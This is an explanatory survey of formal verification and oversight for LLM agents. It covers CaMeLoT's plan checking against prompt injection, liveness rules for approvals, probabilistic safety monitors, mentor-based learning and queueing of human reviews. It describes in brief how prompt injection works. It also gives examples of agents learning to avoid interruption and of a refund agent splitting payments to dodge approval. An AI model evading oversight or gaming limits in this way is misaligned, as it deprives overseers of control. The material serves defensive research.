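A proof that covers any number of claims needs an invariant that every step preserves. *TLAPS-Bench* describes an unfinished proof in which GPT-6 Astra tested its proposed invariant with TLC, a model checker for Lamport's specification language TLA+, by simulating runs of a small model. The invariant was true in every state the simulation reached. But the proof also required that a step from *any* state satisfying the invariant lead to another such state, even if the system never reaches the first one. Simulated runs from the normal starting point can't establish this.

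### Checking an agent's plan before it runs

The refund agent follows a fixed table, but many language-model agents write a new plan for each task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such a plan before the agent calls any tool. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read.

In CaMeL, one language model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second language model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call tools. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and applies its policies at every tool call. Such policies can't naturally express a rule like "every ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated", because no single call breaks it. CaMeL also detects a missing approval only when the plan reaches the action that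 needs it, after the agent has spent time and money on the earlier steps.

CaMeLoT checks the whole plan in four steps:

1. It divides the program into tool calls, calculations, branches and loops.
2. It converts these into states and moves, and labels them with facts such as which tools have already run and whether an argument came from an untrusted source.
3. It gives the result to the model checker nuXmv, together with rules written with the operators A, E, F and G.
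4. If a rule fails, it turns the counterexample into written feedback and has the language model repair the plan. This continues until a plan passes or the repair budget runs out.

For example, an agent might plan to read a chat channel, extract Bob's email address from it and send a message to that address. Anyone could have written the address in the channel, so the checker finds a path on which the agent messages an untrusted recipient. The feedback describes that path.

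Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 existing policies in advance. The other six depend on facts known only while the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. They then ran both systems, without any attacks, on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. In 59 of the remaining 75, the systems agreed on whether to allow the plan.

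### The seven security rules

The second experiment concerns an agent that handles alerts in a company's security operations centre. It can isolate a computer by disconnecting it from the network. The researchers wrote seven rules, shown here with simplified formulas. U means "until", and AX means "in every possible next state".

| Rule | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A[not isolate U confirmed] | confirm the affected computer before isolating it |
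| S2 | AG(strong action → approval requested) | request approval before isolating a computer, blocking an address or disabling an account |
| S3 | AF isolate | isolate the computer at some point |
| S4 | AG(ticket created → AF(resolved or escalated)) | eventually resolve or escalate every ticket |
| S5 | AG(attachments scanned → AX not isolate) | don't isolate in the step right after the scan |
| S6 | AG(isolate, escalate or request approval → ticket exists) | open a ticket first |
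| S7 | AG(block address → address not tainted) | don't block a network address taken from untrusted text |

The researchers wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each of which broke one rule. CaMeLoT accepted the safe plan and caught all seven unsafe ones. The baseline caught only the violation of S7.

The seven-to-one score comes from a comparison with a simplified CaMeL that tracked only untrusted data, using rules the researchers expected that baseline to miss. The test therefore shows that CaMeLoT can express more kinds of rule, but it provides little evidence about how often real agents write plans that break such rules. In a smaller follow-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans, including for a user who was short of time and wanted to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught the bad plans in all four tests, and the baseline caught none.

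### What the rules leave open

S2 requires the agent to request approval, but it doesn't require anyone to grant it. The safe plan requests approval, isolates the computer and resolves the incident without using the reviewer's answer. If the reviewer refuses, the plan isolates the computer anyway, unless the approval tool stops the plan. CaMeLoT can't determine whether the tool does this, because it treats tool calls as black boxes.

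In their introduction, Nikolaou and colleagues give a stronger rule, which allows isolation only with approval. A plan that follows this rule must isolate the computer if the reviewer approves and leave it connected otherwise. But S3 requires isolation on *every* path, so the checker would reject this more careful plan. AG(approved → AF isolate) would probably express the intention better, since it requires the agent to act on an approval without requiring the reviewer to give one.

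*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that checks the decision itself. A reviewer's decision goes into a permanent record along with the evidence for it. A separate program holds the credentials for the external action. Before acting, this program compares the record with the exact content, the current policy and the path the agent took. The design also checks in advance that every risky path contains an approval step. This design closes the gap in S2, but it can't make a silent reviewer decide.

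S4 has a similar gap. An agent that opens a ticket, escalates it and ends its plan satisfies the rule as soon as it escalates, even if nobody ever reads the ticket. The rule is useful against agents that forget open tickets, but it guarantees only delivery to a queue.

To prove more, the model would need a state in which the ticket waits for a person. CaMeLoT represents a tool call as a step that finishes, so it can't represent a call that waits forever for approval. A proof would then succeed only because the model leaves out that failure, as it would in a refund model that lacks the move from *waiting* to *waiting*.

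### Loops as free choices

CaMeLoT also offers AF done as a rule for termination. Suppose a plan scans the attachments of five emails, one after another, and then finishes. The real loop ends after five rounds, but in CaMeLoT's model it can either continue or exit after each round. The model therefore includes a run that continues forever, so AF done fails.

The same problem affects S4 if a loop comes between opening a ticket and resolving it. It didn't arise with the safe plan, which contains no loops. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of loops may block some safe plans, but they describe no fairness assumption that would exclude the endless run.

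The assumption that every loop eventually ends is correct for a loop over five emails but wrong for one that asks for approval until someone answers, as in version 3 of the refund agent. Counting the rounds is safer. If the model records how many emails are left, the checker can prove that the loop ends, as it did with the limited repeats in version 4. This requires a known maximum number of rounds, and a larger maximum means more states to check.

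Free choices add runs that the real plan doesn't have. For rules about all paths, this can cause false alarms but can't hide a violation. For rules about *some* path, it can instead hide a violation, because the added run may be the only one that satisfies the rule.

CaMeLoT can produce rules of this second kind when it derives requirements from a user's request. In one example, the user wants the agent to check for suspicious transactions and change a password if it finds any. The resulting formula is AG(check transactions → EF change password). The model omits branch conditions, so a plan that changes the password only when it finds no suspicious transactions would also pass.

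The language model chose from a fixed list of requirement types, and ordinary code turned its choices into formulas. This derivation worked fairly well, and the result matched the required actions exactly in 85 of 97 tasks. When language models wrote the formulas directly, success varied widely by model. All of GPT-4.1 nano's formulas were valid in 12 tasks, compared with 96 tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5.

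### Requirements for systems of agents

Twelve of the thirty requirements that Allegrini and colleagues list for systems of agents are liveness properties. Six follow a request through the host agent, which must eventually clarify what the user wants, plan the sub-tasks, start them, receive their results, combine them and respond. The other six concern individual sub-tasks. One of them is that a sub-task can't wait forever for another it depends on.

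Their model has no separate state for a sub-task that awaits human approval. For the refund agent, an engineer could make the approval its own sub-task and have the payment depend on it, but would then have to decide what a refusal means.

- If a refusal counts as an error, the payment's dependency never succeeds. The payment stays in the state *awaiting dependency*, which breaks the requirement that no sub-task waits there forever.
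- If a refusal counts as completed, because the reviewer did answer, the payment may start even though the reviewer said no.

A model checker would find the first problem as a loop, and a rule that cancels the payment after a refusal would fix it. The checker would find the second problem only if the engineer had also specified that payment requires a *granted* approval.

Retries cause another loop, in which a failed sub-task can be rescheduled, start and fail again. The requirement that every sub-task eventually ends therefore depends on a limit on retries, as in version 4.

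Allegrini and colleagues list as a fairness requirement that every call to another agent or tool eventually gets a response, but they also describe this as an assumption. A checker searches for violations of a requirement but ignores any run that violates an assumption. If a person has to answer the call, assuming a response amounts to version 2. The paper's definition also accepts a failure such as a timeout as an ending, and an engineer could build a timeout into the software and then check it.

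The researchers specify these properties but don't run a model checker on them, and they leave deriving models from real code to future work. In one application in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, agents publish coded commitments to security reports that they will reveal later. The safety rules prevent the agents from resolving the same commitment twice, but the paper leaves liveness, including the obligation to resolve each commitment eventually, to a later paper.

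### When the agent behaves randomly

A language model may answer the same request differently each time. A classical checker can represent this by treating every possible answer as a possible move. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* similarly allows any sequence of answers from the model in its proofs. This suits safety properties, because the guarantee then covers even the worst answer.

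Requiring a liveness property to hold on every possible run is often too strict. Suppose an agent repeats a call until the language model returns a readable answer, which happens 90% of the time. The property AF closed, which requires every run to eventually reach a closed state, fails because an endless series of unreadable answers is possible, even though the chance of ten in a row is only one in ten billion.

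Dantas and colleagues explain that standard temporal logics give a yes-or-no verdict, whereas the safety of an agent with random behaviour is probabilistic. A classical checker can handle several possible outcomes, but it gives a likely path and an extremely unlikely one the same weight. Of the 38 studies in the survey, 13 rely on temporal logic and only one on probabilistic methods. According to the survey, current verifiers can manage plans of 5 to 30 actions, but not the plans of 50 to 500 or more actions that occur in software engineering.

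Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each move. Suppose a waiting request has a 20% chance of being answered each hour, however long it has already waited. The chance that it is still waiting after *n* hours is 0.8ⁿ, which approaches zero. The request therefore closes with probability 1, even though AF closed fails.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance every hour that the request gets lost, perhaps because the reviewer changes jobs:

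| From waiting to | Probability per hour |
|---|---|
| closed | 20% |
| lost | 1% |
| waiting | 79% |

Let *p* be the probability that a waiting request eventually closes. It may close in the next hour, or it may still be waiting and have the same chance *p* as before. This gives

***p* = 0.20 + 0.79*p*, so *p* = 0.20 / 0.21 ≈ 95.2%**

The checker can also calculate the probability that the request closes within eight hours, which is 0.952 × (1 − 0.79⁸), or about 81%. A customer learns more from this figure than from "eventually" or "not guaranteed".

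In a finite chain with fixed probabilities, AG EF closed guarantees that the case closes with probability 1. The exact percentages don't matter as long as every listed move has some chance of happening. The fixed probabilities replace the fairness assumption. In the example with lost requests, AG EF closed fails because no path leads from *lost* to *closed*.

Using fixed probabilities also assumes that people are as likely to answer an old request as a new one. A request may become less likely to get an answer as newer ones bury it. If the chance is 1/4 in the first hour, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on, half of all requests never get an answer, even though an answer is possible in every hour.

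### Learning the probabilities from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities from recordings of an agent at work. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is one state.

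The software then counts moves between states. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those times the stove was on in the next state, so the probability of that move is 31/184, or 16.85%. The software can also add one to the count of every move that makes sense, so that a rare move missing from the recordings isn't treated as impossible.

While the robot works, a monitor looks up the probability that the robot will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, such as 90%, the monitor halts the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

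The method can also handle deadlines. A countdown starts when a response becomes due and stops when the response arrives. If it runs out, the system enters a permanent violation state. Wang, Wei and colleagues use this for traffic rules, such as moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The same construction could estimate the chance that a reviewer will miss a deadline, so an agent could contact a second reviewer early.

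In tests with a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, stricter thresholds prevented more unsafe behaviour but also stopped more of the work:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| halt if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| halt below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| halt below 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| halt below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
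| warn the language model below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Under the strictest halting rule, most runs ended without an unsafe action but also without a completed task. With warnings, the agent completed many more tasks, presumably because it could still look for another way to finish, but more than five times as many runs were unsafe.

A second test used self-driving software in a simulator. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before each violation. At 50%, it raised false alarms in 75% of the safe cases, and at 70% in all of them. If each alarm went to a human reviewer, the alarms at 70% would not help the reviewer tell safe drives from dangerous ones.

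Wang, Wei and colleagues also prove a statistical guarantee that, with enough recordings, the learned probability of a violation is very likely to be close to the true one. For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the household agent would need between 530 and about 100,000 recordings, depending on the task. Their experiments used 30 per task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the models they tested. The results are evidence that the monitor can be useful, but its percentages may be far off.

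More recordings wouldn't correct a poor choice of states, because the method assumes that the future depends only on the current state. If a refund model records that a request is waiting but not that the reviewer has ignored three reminders, it will give the fourth reminder the same chance of success as the first. The researchers explicitly exclude this kind of error from their guarantee.

### From the model to the running system

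A proof about version 4 applies to the shop's software only if the software behaves like version 4. Suppose the software keeps the number of remaining repeats in memory, and a crash resets this number to two. If the software crashes often enough, the agent can keep asking forever, so the system behaves like version 3 even though the proof is correct.

*RECEIPT* (2026) addresses this kind of gap for agents that send commands to running programs. Its model allows the program to exit between any two steps. Two separate model checkers tested seven properties and reached the same verdicts. The model violated five of the properties without the protocol's rules and none with them. The checkers also confirmed that useful steps, such as replying to a live program, remained possible, so the protocol is not safe only because it does nothing.

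The paper also tests the rules on real processes, without a language model. The tests reproduced four of seven forbidden orders of events when the relevant rule was missing, and passed when it was present. The shop could test its own software similarly, with a reviewer who never answers, a clock that runs fast and a crash between every pair of steps. Such tests can't cover every run, but they can reveal that something is missing from the formal model.

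It also matters whether the agent has to follow what the checker approved. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that TraceFix verifies a protocol for several agents but then gives it to them as prompts, though a monitor watches them while they run. CaMeLoT checks the same program that CaMeL later executes, so a language model can't change the order of the steps. The proof doesn't cover the results of the tool calls.

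For ordinary software, researchers can narrow the gap further by proving properties of the code itself. *TLA-Verus* (2026) translates existing TLA+ specifications into Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust, so that the specification and the program can share a language. It builds on Anvil, which researchers used to prove liveness for controllers in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many computers. A similar proof could cover the refund agent's timer, its repeat counter and the step that closes an expired case. The proof would still rest on assumptions about the language model and the reviewer.

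## Can an agent that asks for help be proved to need less of it?

If an agent keeps escalating one case in a hundred, it will always depend on its reviewers. It needs twice as many answers when it handles twice as many cases, and any of those answers may not come. The agent would depend on people less if it learned from their answers and asked less and less often. Several proofs in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from experience, show that this is possible. Researchers in this field usually call the person who answers the agent's questions a "mentor".

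### Regret and the number of questions

*Regret* is how much less reward an agent earns than a reference, such as the mentor or the best possible agent. If the mentor would have earned 1,000 points and the agent earned 940, its regret is 60. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step approaches zero.

The number of questions can also grow sublinearly. If it grows like the square root of the number of steps, the agent asks 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million. Over the next 10,000 steps it asks only about five more, while an agent that asks at 1% of its steps would ask 100.

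An agent can avoid questions by never asking, or match its mentor by always copying it. It is harder to keep both the number of questions and the regret sublinear. Even an agent that does so keeps asking questions, so every wait still needs either a timeout or a reviewer who answers.

### Learning about traps from an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In the first, an agent earns 1 point per step as long as it chooses action *a*, but if it ever chooses *b*, it earns nothing from then on. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out by trial and error without risking the permanent loss of its reward. Most guarantees for learning by trial and error assume that every mistake is reparable or that someone regularly resets the agent, but neither assumption holds for a refund agent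 that has sent money to a fraudster.

Kosoy's agent can delegate a step to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must choose the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor's habits, and one of these hypotheses is true.

1. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, favouring probable ones, and follows the best plan under it for a while.
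2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under *every* hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps.
3. Otherwise, it delegates the step.
4. It updates its beliefs and removes hypotheses that have become too improbable.

The agent needs to delegate less over time because watching the advisor act helps it tell its hypotheses apart. The hypothesis it is following predicts that the advisor will sometimes take the planned action, while at least one other predicts that the advisor never will.

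The bounds depend on the planning horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. For a horizon of *H* steps, regret grows no faster than *H*^(3/4) and, with high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than *H*^(1/4). Without constant factors, the bounds for a horizon of 10,000 steps are 1,000 for regret and 10 for delegations. But the constant factors grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and the developer has to set the agent up for a particular horizon in advance.

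### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, as long as the true one is on it. The agent considers just enough of the most probable worlds to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those worlds.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculates how much reward the mentor would earn under them. It hands the step to the mentor if that amount exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero.

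Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking approaches zero. As long as the mentor seems clearly better, the agent keeps asking and sees what the mentor's actions lead to. Its remaining models come to make nearly the same predictions about those actions, so the worst-case estimate for copying the mentor rises toward the true value. Since the agent always chooses the plan with the highest worst-case estimate, the mentor can't remain clearly better.

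Another theorem covers disasters that nobody has described to the agent. Suppose the agent has never emptied the shop's bank account. One possible world is identical to the real one, except that all rewards stop forever once the account is empty. No observation can rule this world out until the account is empty. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it very probably keeps considering this world and gives any plan that empties the account a worst-case value of zero. It then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The mentor could still empty the account. The theorem also covers only events that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory.

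These results show that the probability of asking approaches zero, but not how quickly. A probability that falls like one over the natural logarithm of the number of steps would also approach zero, yet it would still be about 7% after a million steps. Cohen and Hutter explain that no regret bound is possible for general environments because they can contain traps. Their agent also needs far too much computation to run, except with very simple sets of models.

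### Asking about unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces beliefs about the world with a measure of similarity. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Its payoff is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. Because even one catastrophe is unacceptable, this *total* regret has to approach zero as the run gets longer.

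The central assumption is *local generalization*. If the mentor recommended an action for one input, taking that action for another input adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks a sublinear number of questions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the next.

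For example, suppose *L* is 1 and the agent asks 100 questions in 10,000 steps, which are divided into 1,000 sections. It has to guess in at least 900 sections, where it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong step carries an average 1 in 4,000 risk of catastrophe, so the agent has about a 32% chance of avoiding one. With 1,000 questions in a million steps and 10,000 sections, that chance falls to about 1 in 77,000.

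The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. At random steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of candidates that were wrong. At other steps, it draws a candidate and takes the action that candidate proposes if the mentor has recommended it for a similar enough input. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

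The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the loss from each. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps the loss from each one small. The check doesn't lead to endless questions because, roughly, each answer covers the inputs around it, and a limited region has room for only so many separate neighbourhoods. Both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero.

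### Earning reward as well

Avoiding catastrophe is a safety goal, which a refund agent might meet by doing nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly the same algorithm also earns almost as much reward as the mentor, even when the agent's actions have irreversible effects.

The proof compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent, and splits the regret into two parts. One part arises because the agent gets into worse situations than the mentor, and the other because it acts worse in the situations it is in. If *R* bounds the total extra risk in the catastrophe problem, the regret over *T* steps is at most (*T* + 1)*R*. The agent's small deviations lead it into worse situations with a probability of at most about *R*, and even then it loses no more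 than 1 point per step.

Suppose a single number describes each situation. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bound for 10,000 steps allows 10 mistakes that each add a risk of 0.01, or 0.1 in total. For 100 million steps, it allows 100 mistakes that each add 0.0001, or 0.01 in total. The total risk is smaller in the longer run because the agent requires closer matches before it acts alone.

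If *n* numbers describe a situation, regret and questions both grow at most like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With the same factors left out, the bound on questions is:

| Steps | One number per situation | Ten numbers per situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 6,600 (66%) |
| 1 million | 32,000 (3.2%) | 534,000 (53%) |
| 100 million | 1 million (1%) | 43 million (43%) |

If ten numbers describe each input, the bound on requests for help falls to 10% of steps only after 10²² steps. A customer's emails, order history and payment records probably need far more than ten numbers. This is an upper bound, so a real agent might ask less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" and suggest starting the agent with existing data. They also concede that the agent has to measure similarity perfectly, while detecting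 unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem.

### Learning despite interruptions

An agent can also learn to ask for help less often by avoiding the rules that require it to ask. If the refund agent earns a reward for closing cases quickly, it may learn to split a 300-dollar refund into three 100-dollar payments that need no approval.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study a similar problem with a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually behaves as though nobody will interrupt it again.

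Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the long-term value of each action by adding the reward just received to a discounted value for the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the one the agent takes.

In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, each reward counts half as much as the one before. Action *a* earns 1 point per step and is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, while action *b* earns 0.9 per step and is worth 1.8. Half the time after the agent chooses *a*, a person interrupts and forces a step that earns nothing. Q-learning ignores the forced step and still values *a* at 2. Sarsa includes it, values *a* at no more than 1.75, and learns to choose *b*, which nobody interrupts. A small change fixes this. When a person interrupts, the modified Sarsa updates its estimate with the action the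 agent would have chosen itself.

The proofs also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If interruptions always worked in some state, the agent could never try its own actions there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one version, the agent on its *n*th visit to a state ignores an interruption with probability 1/√*n* and independently explores with probability 1/√*n*, so it does both with probability 1/*n*. Since the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the agent gets infinitely many chances to explore.

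On the hundredth visit, one interruption in ten still has no effect. That failure rate would be unacceptable for a spending limit on refunds. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps it can't leave. When mistakes are irreversible, the agent has to learn about forbidden actions from a mentor's decisions instead of trying them.

### Late answers

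The four mentor results assume that the mentor answers before the next step. Their proofs still hold if the environment doesn't change while the agent waits, because they measure time in steps, but a million steps might then take a century.

The safety guarantee fails if the situation changes before an answer arrives, because the agent has to act in unfamiliar circumstances without advice. Late answers can also increase the number of questions. One answer might cover 500 similar claims, but if all of them arrive before the reviewer answers the first, the agent asks 500 times.

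Late answers do limited damage to learning if the maximum delay is known. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a program that makes predictions and sees the true result only if it asks. If answers take at most *n* rounds, *n* copies of the program can take turns, so that each has its last answer before its next turn. The original regret bound grows like *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds. The copies don't share what they learn, and each runs for *T*/*n* rounds, so their combined bound is *n*^(1/3) times as large. A maximum delay of eight rounds therefore doubles the bound. The method doesn't help when a decision can't wait or a reviewer may never answer.

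*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the queue in the problem. A language model gives an answer and a confidence level for each question, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to experts. The system learns whether the model was right only after an expert has dealt with the question.

The best rule compares the expected cost of a wrong answer with the cost of adding a question to the queue. If a wrong answer costs 10 dollars and an extra question costs 2 dollars, the system should ask whenever the model's accuracy is below 80%. If a long queue raises the cost of a question to 6 dollars, the system should ask only when accuracy is below 40%. The accuracies are unknown at first, so the researchers' algorithm treats them as low until there is evidence otherwise, since accepting an answer too early would also cut off the feedback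 needed to correct the mistake. Its regret grows at most like √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, despite the delays.

But this regret bound doesn't mean the system will ask less often. The system learns when to ask, but the language model never improves. If the model is right only 60% of the time at some confidence level and the penalty for asking is small, the best rule sends all those cases to experts forever. When the queue is full, the system has to accept the model's answer, however unreliable it is. For large refunds, this would break the approval rule.

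### Mentors who make mistakes

Plaut and co-authors measure the agent against its mentor in both papers, so a poor mentor makes the guarantee worthless. A mentor with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no available mentor is almost always safe.

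The damage can be worse for Kosoy's agent, which assumes that the advisor never risks a trap. Suppose the advisor once approves a fraudulent type of claim by mistake, and nothing bad happens. The agent then rules out every hypothesis under which such approvals are dangerous, because under those hypotheses the advisor would never have approved the claim. It may then approve similar claims without asking. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) also warns that naive trust in an imperfect or adversarial expert can make learning fail, and proposes that the agent also account for how far it trusts the expert.

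*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats an expert's answer as evidence, which the learner may correct. The learner's regret grows at most like √*T* log *T* relative to an ideal learner that already knows the best corrections and when to ask. The refund agent, though, would need other evidence of the right answer to correct a reviewer, such as the result of a later fraud investigation.

A learner can benefit from the guidance of an expert that always fails. In one experiment from *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated object had to cross a slippery frozen lake in which a third of the cells were holes. The expert planned the shortest route without accounting for slipping, and never got across. A learner that kept the expert's general route but could deviate from it reached the goal in 98.5% of attempts, compared with at most 28% for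 three other methods. However, falling into a hole only ended the attempt, so the learner could try again. An agent that gets only one attempt can't discover the expert's mistakes this way.

### A world that keeps changing

The 2024 and 2025 guarantees by Plaut and co-authors allow new kinds of input, which lead the agent to ask more questions, but they require the mentor's policy to stay fixed. If the shop changes its return rules, an old answer may be wrong for an identical claim, and the similarity check won't detect the change.

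*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) analyses learning when the correct answers change gradually, for at most a share Δ of all possible cases at each step. If a learner uses its last *m* answers, the limited number of answers causes an error of about *d*/*m*, where *d* measures how complicated the rule is, and outdated answers add at most about *m*Δ. The total is smallest when *m* = √(*d*/Δ), which gives an error of roughly √(*d*Δ), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

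For example, if *d* is 4 and Δ is 0.0001, the learner should use its last 200 answers, and each source of error contributes about 2%. More experience doesn't remove this error. Hanneke and colleagues cite lower bounds showing that, for some common types of rule, no learner can do much better when the drift never slows. Mistakes then grow in proportion to the number of cases, so regret is no longer sublinear.

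When correct answers drift, an agent that asks less often has to rely on older answers. Under the square-root schedule, the last 200 answers it received after a million cases are spread over the previous 360,000 cases. At this rate of drift, every correct answer could have changed many times in that period. To keep its error near 2 to 4%, the agent has to keep asking at a steady rate.

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee can hold under some kinds of change, because the agent's models of the world and the mentor may depend on the entire history. If the shop relaxes its return policy every December, the agent can learn the pattern. But the change has to follow one of the agent's models, and the theorem still doesn't limit how long the learning takes.

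If the shop announces each policy change, the agent could discard its old answers and start again. With the square-root schedule and a new policy every 10,000 cases, it would ask 100 questions per policy, so its average rate would stay at 1%.

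## When can human reviewers keep up with the requests?

An agent that learns from its reviewers may still have to keep sending them requests at a steady rate, because policies and customers change. Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes. Queueing theory, a branch of mathematics, can estimate how long the requests will wait.

### Waiting times near full capacity

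Three numbers describe a simple review queue. The *arrival rate* λ is the average number of requests per hour, the *service rate* μ is the number one reviewer can decide per hour, and *c* is the number of reviewers. The *utilisation*, ρ = λ/(*c*μ), is the share of the reviewers' total time needed to handle the requests. The queue is stable only if ρ is below 1.

Suppose the shop has two reviewers who take ten minutes per case on average. Each can decide six cases an hour, so together they can decide twelve. The mean wait before a reviewer opens a case is

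**W = P / (cμ − λ)**

where P is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a request arrives. The Erlang-C formula, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, gives this probability. With *a* = λ/μ and *X* = *a*^*c* / (*c*! (1 − ρ)), it is

**P = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X)**

For two reviewers, this simplifies to P = 2ρ²/(1 + ρ). If 10 requests arrive per hour, ρ is 10/12, P is about 0.76, and the mean wait is 0.76/(12 − 10) = 0.38 hours, or about 23 minutes.

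| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 23 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 113 minutes |
| 13 | 108% | no stable value: the backlog grows by one request an hour |

Going from 10 to 11.5 requests an hour adds 15% to the work but makes the wait five times as long. Reviewers can't save the idle minutes of a quiet hour for a busy one, and near full capacity they have few idle minutes to work off a backlog.

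A small change in how often an agent needs help can therefore greatly change how long requests wait. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. If the shop handled 30 tasks an hour, its two reviewers would get about 11.8 requests an hour from the first system and 8.9 from the second. The mean wait would be about four hours with the first system and 12 minutes with the second.

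Repeated work also adds to the load. If reviewers send back a fifth of the requests they look at, ten new requests an hour become 10/0.8 = 12.5 reviews an hour, which is more than the two can manage. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) analyses a similar effect, in which errors missed in review come back later as extra work for the same people. Suppose the reviewers cut their time per case from ten minutes to five, but one case in ten then goes wrong and takes an hour to repair. Each case now takes an average of 5 + 60/10 = 11 minutes, so they can handle fewer cases than before.

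### Served eventually, but later and later

At 13 requests an hour, the queue is overloaded. But AG(waiting → AF closed) still holds if the reviewers keep working and take requests in order of arrival. Each decision reduces the number of requests ahead of any given request, and new ones join behind it, so the reviewers eventually reach it.

However, the wait has no upper limit. After *t* working hours the backlog is about *t* requests, and a new request waits about *t*/12 hours. A customer who files a claim after 120 hours waits 10 hours, and one who files after 1,200 hours waits 100. Liveness holds for all of these customers, so a proof of liveness is little evidence that the shop has enough staff.

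Now suppose the reviewers always take urgent requests first. If 8 urgent and 5 routine requests arrive per hour, the reviewers can also review 4 routine ones. The routine backlog grows, but each request in it is eventually reviewed. If more than 12 urgent requests arrive per hour, the urgent queue eventually stops emptying and routine requests starve. Routine requests can face extreme waits well before that point. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) explains that a congested system with strict priorities almost always contains at least one high-priority customer.

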